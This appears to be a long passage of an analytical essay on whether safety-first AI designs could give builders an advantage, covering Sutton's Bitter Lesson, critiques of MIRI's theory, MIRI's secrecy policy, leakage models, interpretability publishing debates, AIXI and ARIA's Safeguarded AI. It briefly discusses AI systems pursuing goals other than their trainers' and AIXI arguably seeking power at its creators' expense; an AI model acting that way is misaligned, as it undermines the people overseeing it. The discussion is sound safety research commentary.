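Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known argument against built-in structure. It concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit more computation win in the end, by a large margin. Sutton's explanation is based on the falling price of computation. Over the few years of a typical research project, computing power seems fixed, so researchers improve their systems by building in what they know. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, and simpler methods that can use more of it outperform those systems.

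He gave four cases. Most computer-chess researchers had worked on methods that used human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. About 20 years later, search also succeeded in Go, combined with programs that learned by playing themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed features, such as edges, with trained networks. Each time, building in knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off and the knowledge eventually got in the way.

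If Sutton's pattern holds for AGI, a developer who adopts an architecture from safety theory may gain for a few years and then fall behind. That would undercut the claim that the theory's answers help anyone who wants to build an AGI. It also suggests that the institute's staff misjudged their own proviso about hardware. They treated brute force as the exception that might let other builders succeed, whereas Sutton regarded ever-cheaper computation as normal for the field.

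Defenders of formal theory have a reasonable answer to Sutton. He wanted researchers to build in "meta-methods" that can discover the contents of minds, such as ideas about space or objects, rather than build in those contents directly. A theory of how an agent should revise its beliefs or check its own successor looks more like a meta-method, since it contains no knowledge of chess or phonetics. Even Coherent Extrapolated Volition is a procedure for finding values rather than a list of them.

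Cheaper computation does not cancel every advantage in design either. Suppose the price of computation halves every two years and a new architecture needs only a tenth as much of it. The architecture then gives a lead of about six and a half years, and it stays ten times cheaper as long as it works equally well at larger scales. Sutton's lesson is an argument against structure that stops helping as computation grows. It is an open question whether a safety-first design would have this kind of structure, but a rule that permits only provably safe changes is a likely candidate.

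How far the lesson applies is also uncertain. DeLong (2025) reprinted the essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* and asked where the boundary lies around the problems it covers, and what tools people would need beyond it. Safety may fall outside that boundary. Sutton's examples all have a clear measure of success, and their failures do little harm, since a chess program that loses can play again. Researchers trying to prevent a catastrophe have no clear measure of success and cannot try again if they fail.

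### Dewey's doubts about theory that fits no real system

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, one of MIRI's funders, assessed MIRI's theoretical research on "highly reliable agent design". This research aims to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. One topic is logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that would take too long to work out. Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that mistakes in an advanced AI's design could be catastrophic, but he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would apply to the systems people were likely to build.

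He had found no case of anyone using a complete theory of this sort to fix a problem in an AI system or to design a system that avoided the problem. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration much weaker support than MIRI's case required. He also thought that engineers would have to approximate the theory to run it, and that the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

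The small number of supporters among AI researchers also troubled Dewey. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers about five of the papers. Some found individual results novel and impressive, but the reviewers as a group saw little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical work. Karnofsky had earlier raised a similar concern when he asked why insights into AGI had produced nothing that others wanted, but Dewey now had specialists' opinions of actual results.

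Dewey gave about a 20 percent chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if researchers did little other alignment work. He halved this to about 10 percent because he thought another approach, in which AI systems learn to reason from human examples and feedback, was more promising. These estimates are about help with alignment, but they bear indirectly on architectural advantage, since a theory that does not fit real systems can hardly save their builders any effort.

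Nate Soares replied for MIRI that AIXI was a poor test because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose basic theory many engineers rely on, and expected a good account of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. He also compared early design mistakes to a decision about the C programming language in the early 1970s. C's designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and the choice was still causing security holes decades later. The example supports MIRI's view that small early choices matter, but it counts against the hope that rivals will adopt a better foundation, because programmers understood the flaw and kept using C.

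Soares did not expect an AGI's code to be bug-free or literally proven safe. He thought the most likely ways for a careful team to fail were being unable to build AGI at all, or seeing that its AI was misaligned but not knowing how to fix it. This position was more modest than the one Fox had heard, and under it the theory was an aid to understanding rather than a blueprint.

Dewey himself gave a reason not to rely too heavily on the specialists. He believed MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet it too had won few advocates among philosophers. He therefore favoured funding some of MIRI's theoretical work, partly because hardly anyone else would.

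### Christiano's competitiveness requirement

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, started from the AI that people were already building. In 2017 he argued that an alignment method should be "competitive", meaning that the resulting system is about as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build by any means. The method should not need much more data or computation, or extra engineering for each new task, and it should not rule out particular techniques.

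He also gave a more exact version, in which the extra cost can grow as AI becomes more powerful, but more slowly than the total. If C is the total spent on a system and A(C) is the part spent on alignment, then A(C)/C should fall towards zero as C grows. For example, if alignment cost the square root of the total, it would take 10 percent of a budget of 100 units, 1 percent of 10,000 and 0.1 percent of a million.

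Christiano's reason was the kind of arms race the institute had feared in 2010. To keep the least careful developer from winning it, governments or companies would have to agree to share the burden, which becomes harder as the burden grows. He also thought researchers can easily see when a proposal bans a useful technique, but can rarely tell how large a burden the ban will be.

This requirement is relevant to whether other developers would gain by adopting the safe design. An architecture that requires them to give up large trained networks fails it, unless the architecture is at least as good as those networks. The staff who spoke to Fox thought theirs would be better, so the requirement does not refute their view. It does mean that they had to show a working system that performed as well as its rivals, and that a proof of safety was not a substitute.

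In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), Christiano called competitiveness "a key desideratum" and said MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI that does one thing. MIRI's example was an AI that copies a strawberry without doing serious damage elsewhere. Yudkowsky thought getting an advanced AI to do even this safely was at least 90 percent of the problem. People who hold that view would think it too early to demand that safe AI also match the best unsafe AI, because nobody has a safe AI to compare.

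Yudkowsky also doubted that Christiano's own proposal would work. It used many copies of an AI, working together under human guidance, to train a more capable successor. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky wrote that Christiano could answer each difficulty separately, but that he himself saw no single set-up in which all the answers held at once. If Yudkowsky was right, Christiano had shown why a competitive method was desirable but not that one existed.

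Christiano did not accept the argument from a billion self-modifications. He told AI Impacts that people would oversee only a few large changes before AI systems became clever enough to make the original designers' work obsolete. Those systems could then take over keeping their successors aligned. This removes much of the need for a theory that must hold forever, but it relies on the early systems being both capable and willing to help. He still gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve the alignment problem on paper in advance, in a way that required no extra engineering.

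### What trained networks have settled

Large trained networks now lead the field, and developers built them without a formal safety theory. Fox and Sotala were right about the order of events. Developers built extremely capable AI without first solving the institute's problems, which is strong evidence against the idea that every approach but the institute's was hopeless.

However, the winners do not look much like OpenCog, and Sutton described them more accurately. The institute's staff had allowed for success by near-brute force on powerful hardware, so they could claim to have foreseen the method. But their theory still doesn't offer the advantage they expected, because developers who can succeed by brute force need it much less.

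This was not a fair trial of the two approaches either, because the companies that built large networks spent many thousands of times more than the institute did. Their success therefore cannot show how fast a well-funded, theory-led project would have been. Their approach was better at attracting money, though, because investors prefer a method that produces something useful at every stage.

The success of these networks also barely changes the disputed number in the 0.10 against 0.16 comparison, because a system can be highly capable while its safety measures work 40 percent of the time, or never, in the situations that matter most. Yudkowsky has compared training with natural selection, which favoured humans who spread their genes but produced people who mostly do not have that goal. On this view, training a network until it succeeds at a task does not give it the trainer's purpose. Christiano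 preferred to compare training with breeding, because a breeder, unlike evolution, can select for docility on purpose. He thought breeding a friendly animal slightly smarter than humans might well work, and that the animal could then help breed the next one.

A different architecture may also still overtake today's networks. *Foom & Doom 1* disputes the view that large language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence, which it says is held by probably more than 95 percent of the people working on AI alignment. If the paper is right, today's leading developers may still be missing a basic insight, and safety researchers might be the ones to find it. But whoever finds it will have to compete with networks that already work, which was not the case in 2013.

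## The case that the advantage would be real and should not be shared

Some researchers accept that safety research could produce a better AI design, and see this as a reason to keep the design secret. A careless developer may be able to use a discovery years before anyone knows how to make the resulting AI safe. Publishing the discovery would then bring dangerous AI closer, and a design that appeals more to rivals would increase the danger.

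The gap could be long if, as a commenter under *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* suggested, people learn to build an AI that can pursue any goal long before they know which goal to give it. Suppose the general method takes ten years and choosing the goal takes another twenty. If the institute publishes the method in year 10 and a rival needs five years to build from it, the rival has an AGI in year 15, fifteen years before the institute has a safe one.

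The danger depends on whether the general method or the rule for choosing values is harder to work out. Yudkowsky estimated in 2013 that only about 10 percent of the work concerns the rule for choosing values, which implies a much shorter gap between the method and the safe AI. If the same thirty years split that way, the method arrives in year 27 and the safe AI in year 30, so a rival who needs five years to build from the method finishes too late, in year 32. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for people who think that choosing values is most of the problem.

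### MIRI's policy of not disclosing research

Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, announced that the organisation would now keep most results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

The policy covered a new line of research into the foundations of optimisation, the process by which a machine searches for settings that do well at a task. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges a network's numerical settings in the direction that reduces its errors. MIRI wanted an alternative that was as widely applicable and that people could understand and align from the start. It was not trying to beat gradient descent on speed or ease of use. By then it thought only that a successful theory might help other developers.

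Soares used two analogies to explain why this mattered. The harmless case is interval arithmetic, which calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If a quantity lies between 1.9 and 2.1, its square root lies between about 1.37 and 1.45. The bounds guarantee a limit on the error, but the computer does more work than it would with single numbers, so discovering interval arithmetic carries no risk of speeding up anyone's AI. If MIRI's results were like this, Soares wanted to distribute them as widely as possible so that AI developers would build on them.

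Researchers relied on probability and statistics when they discovered machine learning, and they still use both to reason about their algorithms. This is true even though probability theory cannot itself recognise a cat in a photograph, and a programmer can write an image classifier without thinking about it much. A theory of safe optimisation might likewise start new lines of research into more powerful AI. In that case, Soares was much less sure that publishing the theory would do good.

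MIRI did not think it could tell in advance which kind of result it would get. It called its work "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. Such work produces basic concepts, and their uses may appear only five or ten years later, in ideas that other people build on them. Soares concluded that MIRI should release results cautiously and perhaps after very long delays. He acknowledged that the worry would fade if AGI was close, because a new theory would not have time to influence how others built it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

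The uncertainty also got in the way of the research. Soares reported that he and his colleagues shied away from ideas when they hadn't had time to consider the consequences. Researchers said they could think more freely at MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. The new policy let them tell a colleague about an idea first and consider its dangers only before making it public. The researchers' own impressions are some evidence of this benefit, but they don't measure it.

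Soares's other, less dramatic reason for not sharing the early results was that they were of little use to anyone else. Machine-learning researchers did not use logical induction, MIRI's method for handling logical uncertainty. He compared MIRI's current work to Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. MIRI was withholding work that it thought nearly useless to others at the time, partly because it might later prove too useful. These beliefs are compatible, but together they left outsiders unable to judge whether the work had any value.

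Soares expected substantial costs, and said they were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and judge their ability.
- It would do less to speed up the work of safety researchers elsewhere.
- It would get less criticism and fewer ideas from outside.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

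He planned to offset some of the policy's harm to recruitment, was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, and expected the remaining drawbacks to take full effect. He recognised that sharing a result later leaves others less time to build on it and makes it more likely that someone will waste effort rediscovering it, but he thought the policy would make MIRI's own research faster overall.

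MIRI did not intend the secrecy to be permanent and could later share a finding with the public, other closed research groups, or an AI project that cared about the common good and took security seriously. Yudkowsky had set a similar condition in 2013. The secret research fell short of its leaders' hopes, and MIRI began to wind it down in 2020, so nobody found out which analogy would have fitted a finished theory.

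### How much leakage is too much

Three years before MIRI's announcement, Gooen and Shovelain tried to quantify the worry in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015). They used "leakage" to mean the progress towards AGI that safety research produces as a by-product. Their model also includes a "friendliness ratio", F/G, where F is the amount of research still needed for a safe AGI and G is the amount still needed for an AGI of any kind. They did not define the units precisely, but assumed that the two amounts are comparable and that F is larger.

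Suppose 2,000 units of safety research (F) and 20 units of AGI research (G) remain to be done, a ratio of 100. A project then produces 20 units of safety research and 1 unit of AGI research. That leaves 1,980 and 19 units, and the ratio rises to about 104. If the rest of the world produces one unit of AGI research a year, safety researchers originally had to average 100 units a year for 20 years. Now they have to average about 104 a year for 19 years. The project has left the world in a slightly worse position, even though it produced 20 times as much safety research as AGI research.

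In general, a project that yields f units of safety research and g units of AGI research changes the ratio from F/G to (F − f)/(G − g). This lowers the ratio only if the project's leakage ratio, g/f, is below G/F. In the example, the limit is 1 percent and the project's leakage ratio was 5 percent.

With 200 units of AGI research remaining instead of 20, the limit rises to 10 percent. Gooen and Shovelain imagined an organisation using this limit to choose among three projects. It would reject a rat simulation, with a leakage ratio of 0.17, and accept a mathematics paper at 0.09 and some technical advocacy at 0.07. They invented these figures, and nobody knows how to measure real ones.

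Passing this test does not guarantee that safety wins, so they also modelled a group that takes responsibility for finishing the safety research in time. Let the group produce s units of safety research a year and leak a, while the outside world produces A units of AGI research and almost no safety research. The safety research takes F/s years and the AGI research takes G/(A + a). The group therefore succeeds only if s is greater than (F/G) × (A + a). Suppose F is 2,000, G is 200 and A is 10:

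| Group's safety research per year | Leakage limit per year | Limit as a share of its safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 120 | 2 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 9% |

A fast group can tolerate more leakage than a slow one, which has to prevent nearly all of it. But secrecy can itself slow a group down, as MIRI's list of its drawbacks implies. In the model, a group that produces 200 units a year while leaking 15 will lose. It can avoid this by stopping all leakage, provided that secrecy cuts its output by less than half. The model therefore supports secrecy only when the lost output would hurt the group less than the leakage.

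In the model, research counts as leaked only if it reaches the people who later build AGI. Gooen and Shovelain concluded that safety organisations could share risky findings with one another as long as they kept them from everyone else. They also thought AGI developers might miss the useful parts of safety papers if they and safety researchers read separate literatures.

The model relies on strong assumptions. It treats F and G as fixed thresholds, and assumes that AGI will be unfriendly if the world reaches G first and friendly if it reaches F first. The version with the group also assumes that research proceeds at steady rates and that the group's work does not affect what outsiders do. This last assumption rules out the main hope behind sharing, that a published safety idea will lead other people to do more safety research. One of the model's authors described the assumption that the first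 threshold reached settles the outcome as the most controversial, "and hopefully false". The model is not very useful if people have a long time to work on an AGI's safety while it develops.

Jessica Taylor, who worked on MIRI's kind of theory, objected to treating safety research and AGI research as separate. She thought that safety research might reduce building a Friendly AI to an ordinary AGI problem. Her example was a proposal by Christiano that developers might be able to implement with reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards. She was not sure the proposal worked. If it did, every later improvement in reinforcement learning would also help to build the safe system, and leakage would be much less of a worry. She did not rule out that 20 highly competent "mathematician-philosophers" could find such a reduction in 20 years.

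The authors replied that their model could accommodate this. F would be the research needed to find the reduction, and if that was easy, the acceptable leakage would be high. Taylor agreed that the framework could work with her assumptions, but she added a second stage. After finding the reduction, developers would still have to create the AGI abilities it required. A safe AI would probably need more of these abilities than a dangerous one, so developers would be able to build the dangerous one first. She thought they would have to develop the abilities in secret and avoid leaving them "lying around for too long in too many hands".

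Her objection thus moves the need for secrecy from the start to the end and makes it more alarming. The authors replied that a working recipe for AGI would be among the most dangerous secrets in history, and doubted that any group could keep it for more than 20 years.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

The dispute became more practical in 2023, when researchers began to worry about mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, 2023) sets out the considerations and collects other researchers' opinions.

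They described three ways in which such work could make AI more capable. A researcher might stumble on a better design, though they knew of no case where this had happened. A finding might also inspire someone else's design. Two recent papers, one of which introduced the H3 architecture, had cited Anthropic's study of induction heads, parts of a network that help it continue a repeated pattern, as a core motivation. Finally, developers could use interpretability tools to check quickly whether a change to a model had worked, and so improve it faster.

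This record was thin, since most advances in AI had come from broad insights and trial and error. Hobbhahn and Chan did not find it reassuring. They thought a tool's value for safety was probably proportional to its value for capabilities, so interpretability might have done little harm only because it was not yet very useful for anything. They also expected a few discoveries to account for most of the effect. A real understanding of how networks store many concepts in the same components, for example, might cut the computation that language models need by a factor of ten. Safely publishing several minor results would therefore be very weak evidence about the risk of publishing that one.

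They recommended matching the audience to the risk. Researchers would show a fundamental insight to a few trusted people first, and would widely publish low-risk work, such as another example of a known mechanism. For work between these extremes, they could post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, or release a preprint for academics. Researchers who share too little can easily share more later, but they can't withdraw an idea that other people have read.

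Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, made the most direct case for an architectural advantage. He thought alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that roughly matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He expected that anyone who could do that would probably also know how to build far better models, because he saw little sign that existing architectures, found largely by guesswork, were close to the limit. He wanted researchers to start setting up confidentiality agreements and trusted networks before they needed them.

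A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* summed up the same view as "it's all one tech tree". Physicists could not have developed a branch of quantum mechanics that led only to reactors and not to bombs, and the commenter doubted that the safe and dangerous uses of a theory of neural networks could be separated any more easily. On this view, whoever solves alignment will have learned most of what it takes to build a powerful AGI. This is the institute's old claim about architecture, used here as a reason for caution.

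Soares argued for secrecy at a later stage. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he supported interpretability research and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve AI. He also thought secrecy would hinder the field's growth, which he considered important. But he expected that if the research succeeded well enough to matter for safety, it would produce serious capability gains first, and he wanted researchers to stop sharing it publicly before then. Ideally, a large community would share everything internally and promise not to use it to build stronger AI. He thought it much more urgent to stop people from publishing research that was openly about capabilities.

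This proposal avoids most of the early drawbacks of secrecy, but researchers would have to recognise in advance when sharing their work would become dangerous. MIRI's own reasoning in 2018 suggests that they might not, because a basic concept can look harmless for years and be widely known by the time its danger is clear.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wanted a large, thriving field and strongly opposed secrecy or paralysis. He thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone build stronger AI without improving anyone's understanding, but he considered it hopeless to trace every indirect effect. He thought it mattered more which projects researchers chose than whom they shared the results with, because they could usually find something better to do than work that would cause harm if published. Stephen Casper, then at MIT, pointed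 out that methods that make networks more interpretable usually make them perform worse. Such methods resemble interval arithmetic, and Casper thought it might be especially important to publish them.

Several commenters defended openness on the grounds that so few people worked on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that a published interpretability result would speed up the smaller field far more in relative terms. This would be a good argument if each field used only its own results, but it is weaker if capabilities researchers can use interpretability results too, because the same paper then reaches many more people who want to build stronger AI. James Payor, who favoured keeping research within trusted groups, thought capabilities researchers would get more out of the same finding because it was easier to improve a network than to understand it.

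Another defence of openness was that software tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them, which can't happen if the tools are secret. The commenter who argued this preferred a world in which AI was six months further ahead but every developer could easily look inside a model. Payor replied that someone could build an AGI out of well-understood parts and still not understand the AGI. The commenter's argument is strong for tools that find faults in existing models, but much weaker for publishing a new theory of why one architecture learns better than another.

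Shovelain returned to the question that July. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023), which Elliot McKernon wrote from Shovelain's ideas, recommends choosing safer topics within the field. It treats research into an AI's values as safer than research into its plans, because developers could use an account of how it plans to make it plan better. It also recommends explanations meant for people over explanations that an AI could use to improve itself. This advice is more practical than the 2015 ratio, since a researcher can follow it without knowing F or G.

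### From keeping secrets to banning research

Interpretability researchers have mostly continued to publish. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) surveys what the field had yet to solve, and its co-authors include Bushnaq, Nanda, Casper and researchers at Anthropic. Bushnaq's co-authorship does not mean he had changed his mind, because a list of unsolved problems reveals much less than a solution. But the separate, closed community that Soares wanted has not replaced open publication.

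Some people now treat better models, the feared by-product of interpretability research, as a goal. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, credits many fundamental improvements to the study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another. It urges researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to better models. Companies also have commercial reasons to want such methods. Amodei has noted that opaque models are hard to use where the law requires an explanation for each decision.

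Secrecy has meanwhile become common for reasons that have little to do with MIRI's. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) reports that leading AI companies keep some safety work to themselves, and suggests that this is probably mostly because they lack time to publish it, and possibly also because of competition.

MIRI and its leaders used to guard their own results, and now they are trying to stop other people's research. In *Why a research ban?*, on the website of their 2025 book about superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that better algorithms are as dangerous as better hardware, because if an advance let people train powerful AI on ordinary computers, governments could no longer prevent superintelligence by controlling specialised chips. They want to make it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms, and estimate that this would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and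 nearly all companies.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) turned this into a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. According to MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026), Article VIII would restrict training methods that significantly raise general AI capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing power needed. As a precedent, MIRI cites the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which classifies certain nuclear information from the moment someone thinks of it.

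The restriction depends on what a method does, regardless of why someone developed it. A safety technique that only added a guarantee, as interval arithmetic does, would remain legal. A safe architecture that was also much more efficient or capable could fall under Article VIII, and the larger the advantage, the stronger the case for restricting it. An international body staffed by the signatories would decide which research to monitor and which to prohibit. Its officials would often have to judge what a new idea might lead to. In 2018, MIRI did not trust itself to make that judgment even about its own work.

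## What happened when systems were built from theory

People who want to share a theory of safety and those who want to keep it secret both assume it could lead to a system worth copying. That assumption is easiest to test in ordinary software, because programmers can often state exactly what a program must never do.

### Software with an exact definition of safety

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for checking that a design or program matches a precise description of what it should do. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has used them for more than a decade. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that formal methods made some products faster. Engineers who modelled how the Aurora database confirms a transaction found a way to cut the network round trips from two to one and a half with no loss of safety. Another team sped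 up encryption code on Amazon's own processor by as much as 94 percent and proved the faster version correct. Brooker and Desai think such checks let naturally cautious engineers try bolder designs.

The programming language Rust is closer to what the Singularity Institute had in mind, because safety is part of its foundations. Its compiler rejects most code that could read or overwrite the wrong part of a computer's memory, an error attackers often exploit. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compared Rust with C++ in Google's phone operating system. Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 percent less time in review. Google had to undo medium and large changes about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++.

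Vander Stoep also estimates that Rust code has at least 1,000 times fewer memory vulnerabilities per line. That ratio is based on a single bug in five million lines, which Google caught before release, so the exact figure means little. The productivity figures are more reliable, although programmers may choose Rust for different jobs. They look like a software version of the negative alignment tax. It would probably pass Herd's test, because removing Rust's checks would bring back mistakes that reviewers now rarely see.

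The seL4 kernel has stronger guarantees than Rust but far fewer users. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system, and seL4's developers proved that its code does what its specification says. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that it also sets the standard for speed among kernels of its type, and that the US military invited hackers to take over an seL4-based drone in 2021 and all of them failed. But seL4 comes without a file system, networking or device drivers, and few people have the expertise to build good systems on it. Most of the successful deployments involved seL4's creators or companies that hired several graduates of the creators' university. Ready-made systems built on seL4 have recently begun to make it easier to use, and it now runs in some mass-produced electric cars.

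These successes depended on exact definitions, which trained networks lack. Rust's memory rules mean the same thing in every program, but nobody has a comparable rule for keeping an AI from harming people. A network also has no equivalent of seL4's 8,500 lines of C, each with a purpose its programmer could explain.

### AIXI, an ideal agent that nobody can run

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, starts from a definition of ideal behaviour. An AIXI agent takes an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and then acts again. It does not know how its world works, so it considers every computer program that could have produced everything it has experienced so far. Short programs count for more than long ones. The agent then follows the plan, π, that maximises

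Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(π, q)

The sum covers every program q that fits the past, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A plan π specifies what to do after every possible observation. R(π, q) is the total reward π would earn over a fixed number of future steps if q were the true description of the world.

Suppose only two programs fit, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight. Plan A would earn 1 point if the shorter program is true, plan B would earn 5 points if the longer one is true, and each would earn nothing otherwise. With weights of 4 and 1, plan A scores 4 and plan B scores 5, so AIXI chooses B, even though B will probably earn nothing.

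If the shortest program that describes the world is K bits long, this method of prediction guarantees that the expected sum of the squared errors in the agent's predicted probabilities never exceeds K × ln 2, however long the agent runs. For a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 693, or less than 0.0007 per step when averaged over a million steps.

No computer can carry out the calculation. It involves infinitely many programs, and some of them run forever without producing the next observation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that never finish. Even with a perfect model of the world, the agent would face a planning problem that grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead.

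Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built the first version of AIXI that could run on an ordinary computer. They replaced the set of all programs with a family of much simpler models that predict the next signal from at most the last 96 bits of experience. They also replaced the complete search through possible futures with a sample, usually of several hundred, concentrated on the moves that looked best so far. AIXI gave them a target to approximate, but they adapted both techniques from existing methods.

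They tested the agent on small games and puzzles, where it did at least as well as two rival general-purpose learning programs. With enough practice and search it came close to perfect play:

| Task | Steps of practice | Search time per move |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Working out which door hides a tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
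| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

The agent started without knowing the rules of any of these games, but half a million moves is a lot of practice for a game as simple as noughts and crosses. The tests also required little planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced their search method with a simpler one, the agent did much worse only on a harder version of the tiger puzzle.

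The most demanding test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could sense only its immediate surroundings. A complete search just four moves ahead would have covered about 2 × 10^31 combinations of actions, observations and rewards. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

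This was a respectable result for its time, and it showed that a theory of ideal behaviour could guide the design of a working program. But it did not lead to a competitive line of AI systems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Hutter, acknowledges that practical algorithms that scale up have still not been found and that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. The report compares the theory with thermodynamics, which does not tell an engineer how to build a modern combustion engine.

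Genewein and colleagues think the theory may help explain why today's method works. On this view, a large network that learns to predict text from across the internet roughly approximates the ideal predictor inside AIXI, and the approximation improves with scale. The theory would then suggest adding explicit planning. Developers have been adding tools for search and planning anyway, so AIXI mostly gives them a possible explanation of their success. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that people may build superintelligence before anyone has properly connected the theory with deep learning.

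A rival who did build from AIXI would get no safety from it. According to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. AIXI's optimality also depends on its starting assumptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent is almost certain that it will never receive another reward if it departs from some arbitrary routine, so it sticks to the routine and never discovers its mistake.

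AIXI also cannot represent itself as a part of the world that could break or change. It considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and AIXI is not computable, so no world it considers can contain AIXI. The original theory therefore left out the question of an AI that rewrites itself, which Yudkowsky thought most important. Researchers have recently extended the theory to agents that can reason about themselves and about one another.

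### MIRI's search for a replacement for gradient descent

Between 2017 and 2020, the institute, by then called MIRI, made its own attempt to build from new foundations by secretly searching for an alternative to gradient descent. Suppose a network had a single adjustable number, w, and its error was (w − 3)². Starting from w = 0, gradient descent calculates which direction reduces the error and moves w a short distance that way. It might move w to 0.6, then to 1.08, and continue towards 3. A large network has billions of these numbers. Engineers choose how to measure the error and how far to move at each step, but nobody decides what any particular number is for, which is a large part of why trained networks are so hard to understand.

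MIRI wanted a replacement that people could understand from the start, and this work was more practical than its earlier theory. Researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. MIRI recruited engineers as well as mathematicians. The researchers also looked for parts of thinking that a program could carry out in a way people could follow.

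MIRI no longer sought the decisive advantage that staff had described to Fox. Nate Soares wrote in 2018 that the new algorithms were not going to sort pictures of cats "anytime soon". MIRI judged its results by how much confusion they removed, which made progress hard to measure, and few outsiders could check it. Soares said nobody on the team expected the research to fail soon.

By December 2019 the team felt it was making steady progress but was disappointed with its concrete results. A year later, MIRI (2020) published Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. This was partly because they thought AGI might arrive before such slow research could produce anything useful. Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was inherently too hard, or the underlying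 theory was flawed.

Whether the idea is worth trying again depends on which explanation is right. If MIRI executed it badly, a better team could try again. If the problem is too hard for a few dozen people, a larger effort might solve it, or one helped by AI systems that can do some of the research. If the theory is wrong, there is no reason to try again. Some of the staff still believed in the theory enough to attempt a rescue, but outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the work is unpublished.

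This was probably the closest anyone has come to carrying out the institute's old plan. MIRI spent about $7.4 million in 2020, roughly 15 times its annual budget of a decade earlier, though some of that paid for other research and for moving staff during the pandemic. The people in charge had thought about the problem longer than almost anyone else. At the outset they gave up the goal of outperforming machine learning, and they still did not produce a foundation they wanted to keep building on. Their failure is evidence against the idea that a careful team would find such a foundation fairly easily once it stopped copying everyone else, though one small team's failure cannot show that none exists.

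MIRI's public research continued on a smaller scale. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, for example, deals with reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner is considering. Any real agent is in this position because it is much smaller than the world it lives in. Infra-Bayesianism improves on the kind of theory behind AIXI but remains theoretical.

In 2023 MIRI turned mainly to policy and public communication because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its recent work includes a memo, updated in October 2026, that collects statements by Chinese officials on international AI governance.

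### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

A more recent attempt starts from the assumption that developers will keep training large networks. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, launched Safeguarded AI in 2024. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out a system in which a trained network may act only after a proof that it will stay within agreed limits. Take a network that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid:

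1. AI models and human experts write a mathematical model of the grid and everything that might affect it, and people audit the result.
2. They write a specification, which might set a maximum probability for a certain kind of harm.
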